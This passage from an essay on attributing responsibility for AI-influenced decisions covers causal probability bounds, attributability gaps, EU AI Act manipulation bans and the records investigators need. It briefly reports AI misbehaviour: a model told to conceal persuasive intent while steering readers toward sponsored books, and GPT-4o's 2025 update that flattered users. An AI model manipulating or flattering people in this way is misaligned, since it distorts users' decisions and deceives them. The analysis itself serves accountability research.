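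Real savers differ, so the answer is probably somewhere in between. If the update never lowers anyone's chance of choosing A (a weaker condition than monotonicity), the probability of necessity is between 2.6% and about 44% under Watson and Beckers's bounds. The claim that nearly everyone would have chosen A anyway is therefore correct only if people's choices are settled and nobody moves away from A.

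Courts have sometimes used a related rule, holding a defendant responsible if exposure at least doubles the risk, because the probability of necessity is then at least 50% if there is no confounding. Tian and Pearl call this rule conservative, since the true probability can be higher than the formula's. In the running example, the new version multiplies the share choosing A by only 1.03, far below the required factor of two. Stronger steering can meet the rule. In the experiment with sponsored books, 26.8% of readers chose one with placement alone and 61.2% did with persuasion, which is about 2.3 times the share. Someone in the persuasion group who chose a sponsored book would therefore more likely than not have chosen an unsponsored one without the persuasion, although with about 400 readers per group the true ratio could be slightly below two.

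Records of ordinary use can sometimes narrow the range. Tian and Pearl give an invented example of a patient who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 without it, so the simple formula gives a probability of 12.5%. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. But 28 people who avoided it did die, which leaves no such deaths among the users. Both users who died must therefore have died because of the drug, and the probability is 100%. (The explanation is that the terminally ill patients avoided it.)

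The numbers are deliberately extreme, but the method could help with AI advice. A supplier with both a randomised trial and records of who normally asks the model about pensions could learn more about those users than from the trial alone. Tian and Pearl warn that the approach assumes people's susceptibility stays constant between the observation and the decision under study. This is more plausible when susceptibility depends on a patient's genes than when it may change with the news a saver reads.

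### Whose decision it is

Zeiser (2024) argues in *Owning Decisions* that owning a decision depends on more than whether a person would have made the same choice anyway. Zeiser separates three senses of responsibility. *Accountability* concerns who deserves blame or punishment, *answerability* concerns who can explain and justify a decision, and *attributability* concerns whose values the decision expresses. Zeiser thinks AI advice threatens attributability most.

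Zeiser gives the example of Susan, a recruiter who values diversity, team spirit and specialist skills and uses an AI tool to rank candidates. The tool weighs work experience, education and a stated commitment to diversity, but Susan can't see exactly how. If she follows its ranking, her decision partly reflects value judgements she never endorsed. Zeiser calls this an *attributability gap*. It can exist even if the tool makes no factual mistakes, and even if its value judgements happen to match Susan's, because she hasn't had the chance to accept them as her own.

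Silent updates make the problem worse. Suppose Susan examines the tool in March, agrees with how it weighs experience, and relies on it. If the supplier changes that weight in April without telling her, her agreement in March can't make her decisions in May her own in Zeiser's sense, because she agreed to a different weighting.

One objection is that people always depend on judgements they have not checked. Doctors rely on studies that other scientists designed, and recruiters rely on references. Zeiser accepts that some outsourcing of judgement is unavoidable in practice, but thinks machine learning differs because developers make value judgements at many stages, often by intuition. This seems to be a difference of degree, since references also reflect hidden preferences. Zeiser concedes that ownership comes in degrees, and that a gap matters only where individual judgement is important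 to the decision.

Another reply is that people who accept advice they could have rejected make it their own. The judges in Kentucky, for example, could override a recommendation in a few words. This reply is stronger when people know what the advice assumes, and weaker for the many participants in the book experiment who did not notice the steering and so could not consider rejecting it.

Zeiser suggests making a tool's values visible, letting users adjust them, or limiting the tool to providing information. The experiment with crisis calls gives some support to the last option, since participants largely ignored biased flags but followed biased recommendations. But the information a tool provides also reflects values. A developer who considers a missed case of violence worse than an unnecessary police visit will set a lower threshold for flags, and the clinician who sees a flag may disagree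 with that choice.

The supplier and the user can still be to blame. A manager can take the blame for an employee's decision, and a company can agree in advance to accept liability for its tool. Dividing blame becomes harder when several systems contribute. Suppose a saver consults two assistants, both recommend fund A, and either recommendation alone would have persuaded the saver. Removing just one would not have changed the saver's choice, so neither assistant is responsible under a simple counterfactual test.

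Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, address such cases for groups of AI agents that command robots. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1 / (k + 1), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before removing that cause made a difference. For either assistant, k is 1, because the other assistant's recommendation would have to disappear too, so each has a responsibility of one half. These degrees are not shares of the blame and need not add up to one.

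Du and Chen also report separately whether a party had a duty, whether it broke that duty, whether the breach caused the outcome, and what harm resulted. For example, a supplier could break a promise to announce updates even if the unannounced update changed no decisions. Their system assumes that investigators can rerun the events with one message removed, which they could do with a pinned copy of a model but not with a saver.

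### The legal test in the EU AI Act

European law already contains a version of the counterfactual question. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans placing an AI system on the market, or using it, if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
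- This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result is significant harm to them or to someone else, or such harm is reasonably likely.

A companion ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but not subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques.

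Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, these conditions must all be met, and there must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm. An authority therefore does not have to establish with certainty what went on in one person's mind. It can also consider effects on a group, so a randomised trial could be useful evidence. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means.

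The rise from 55% to 60% in the running example would probably not break this law. It would change 15,000 decisions per million people, but through a slightly different mix of reasonable recommendations, without deceiving people or clearly impairing their ability to decide. The concealed persuasion in the book experiment comes closer to breaking it, because the researchers told the model to hide its intent and it changed many choices, but choosing the wrong ebook is hardly significant harm. A system that used the same techniques to sell unsuitable pensions would be much more likely to break the law.

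The ban covers a technique's effect as well as its objective, so it can apply without intent to harm. According to the guidelines, a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its developer wanting it to. That could matter for a model that learns to flatter users because they rate flattery highly. The ban does not cover ordinary persuasion or lawful advertising, so an investigator would still have to show that the model's behaviour was manipulative.

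The bans on manipulation and exploitation have applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine for breaking the new ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The same maximum applies to the manipulation ban.

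Separate rules for general-purpose models may be more useful for detecting small shifts, because they do not require proof that someone's decision changed. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that companies must document certain information, that the Commission can interview their staff, and that the rules cover "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk. These rules might expose a five-point tilt toward a pension fund, depending on what the Commission asks companies to record.

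### The records that attribution requires

No single organisation usually holds everything that an investigator would need:

| Record | What it helps to establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated log of changes to the weights, system prompt, filters and routing | Whether and when the model changed | The supplier, and any company that hosts the model or adds its own instructions |
| Version identifier for each reply | Which version each person used | The supplier, and companies that store the identifier if they receive one |
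| Prompts and replies | How the advice and people's questions changed | The supplier and the company running the chatbot |
| Order in which users received the update, and any random assignment | Who can serve as a comparison group | Whoever controls the release |
| Decisions and their outcomes | Whether behaviour changed and who gained or lost | Banks, hospitals, shops and the users themselves |
| A working copy of the old version | What the old version would have recommended | The supplier, or anyone if the weights are public |
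| Records of the training run | Which part of training produced the shift | The developer |

Meta had both the log of its feed changes and the data on what people saw and did, so it could have joined them without help. AI suppliers would usually find this harder, because a saver may ask a chatbot about funds and then buy one on a pension provider's website. To link the conversation to the purchase, the supplier and the provider would have to match their records, which raises privacy problems that a log of model changes does not.

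Training records can help explain a shift in a model's behaviour after someone has found it. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how a model would behave without one stage of its training. The method traces the effect of each training step forward to the finished model, so the model does not have to be retrained. In tests on image and text tasks, it identified stages that had taught models misleading associations. Its estimates are approximate and apply only to the model's behaviour. It could help OpenAI find which part of the April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter people, but not who acted on the flattery.

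Investigators also have to trust the records. A company facing a lawsuit could alter its log, or a fault could delete part of it. Du and Chen propose that each message's author sign it with a cryptographic key, and that the system regularly publish a short code computed from all the messages so far. Anyone holding that code could detect a later change or deletion. The code can't reveal influences that were never logged, such as a conversation on someone's personal phone.

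An investigator with a working copy of the old version could send it a saver's original question hundreds of times. If the old version recommended A in 55% of its replies and the new version in 60%, that would be good evidence about the advice the saver might have received. Du and Chen note that, for models only the supplier can run, such replays give statistical evidence instead of an exact repetition. If the supplier retires the old version without having published its weights, investigators can't run these replays.

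A pension provider can create some of these records without the supplier's cooperation. It can send the model a fixed set of questions every day, store the replies, and log each version name it receives alongside the fund the saver chooses. If it also controls when savers move to a new version, it can move a random half first and use the rest as a comparison group.
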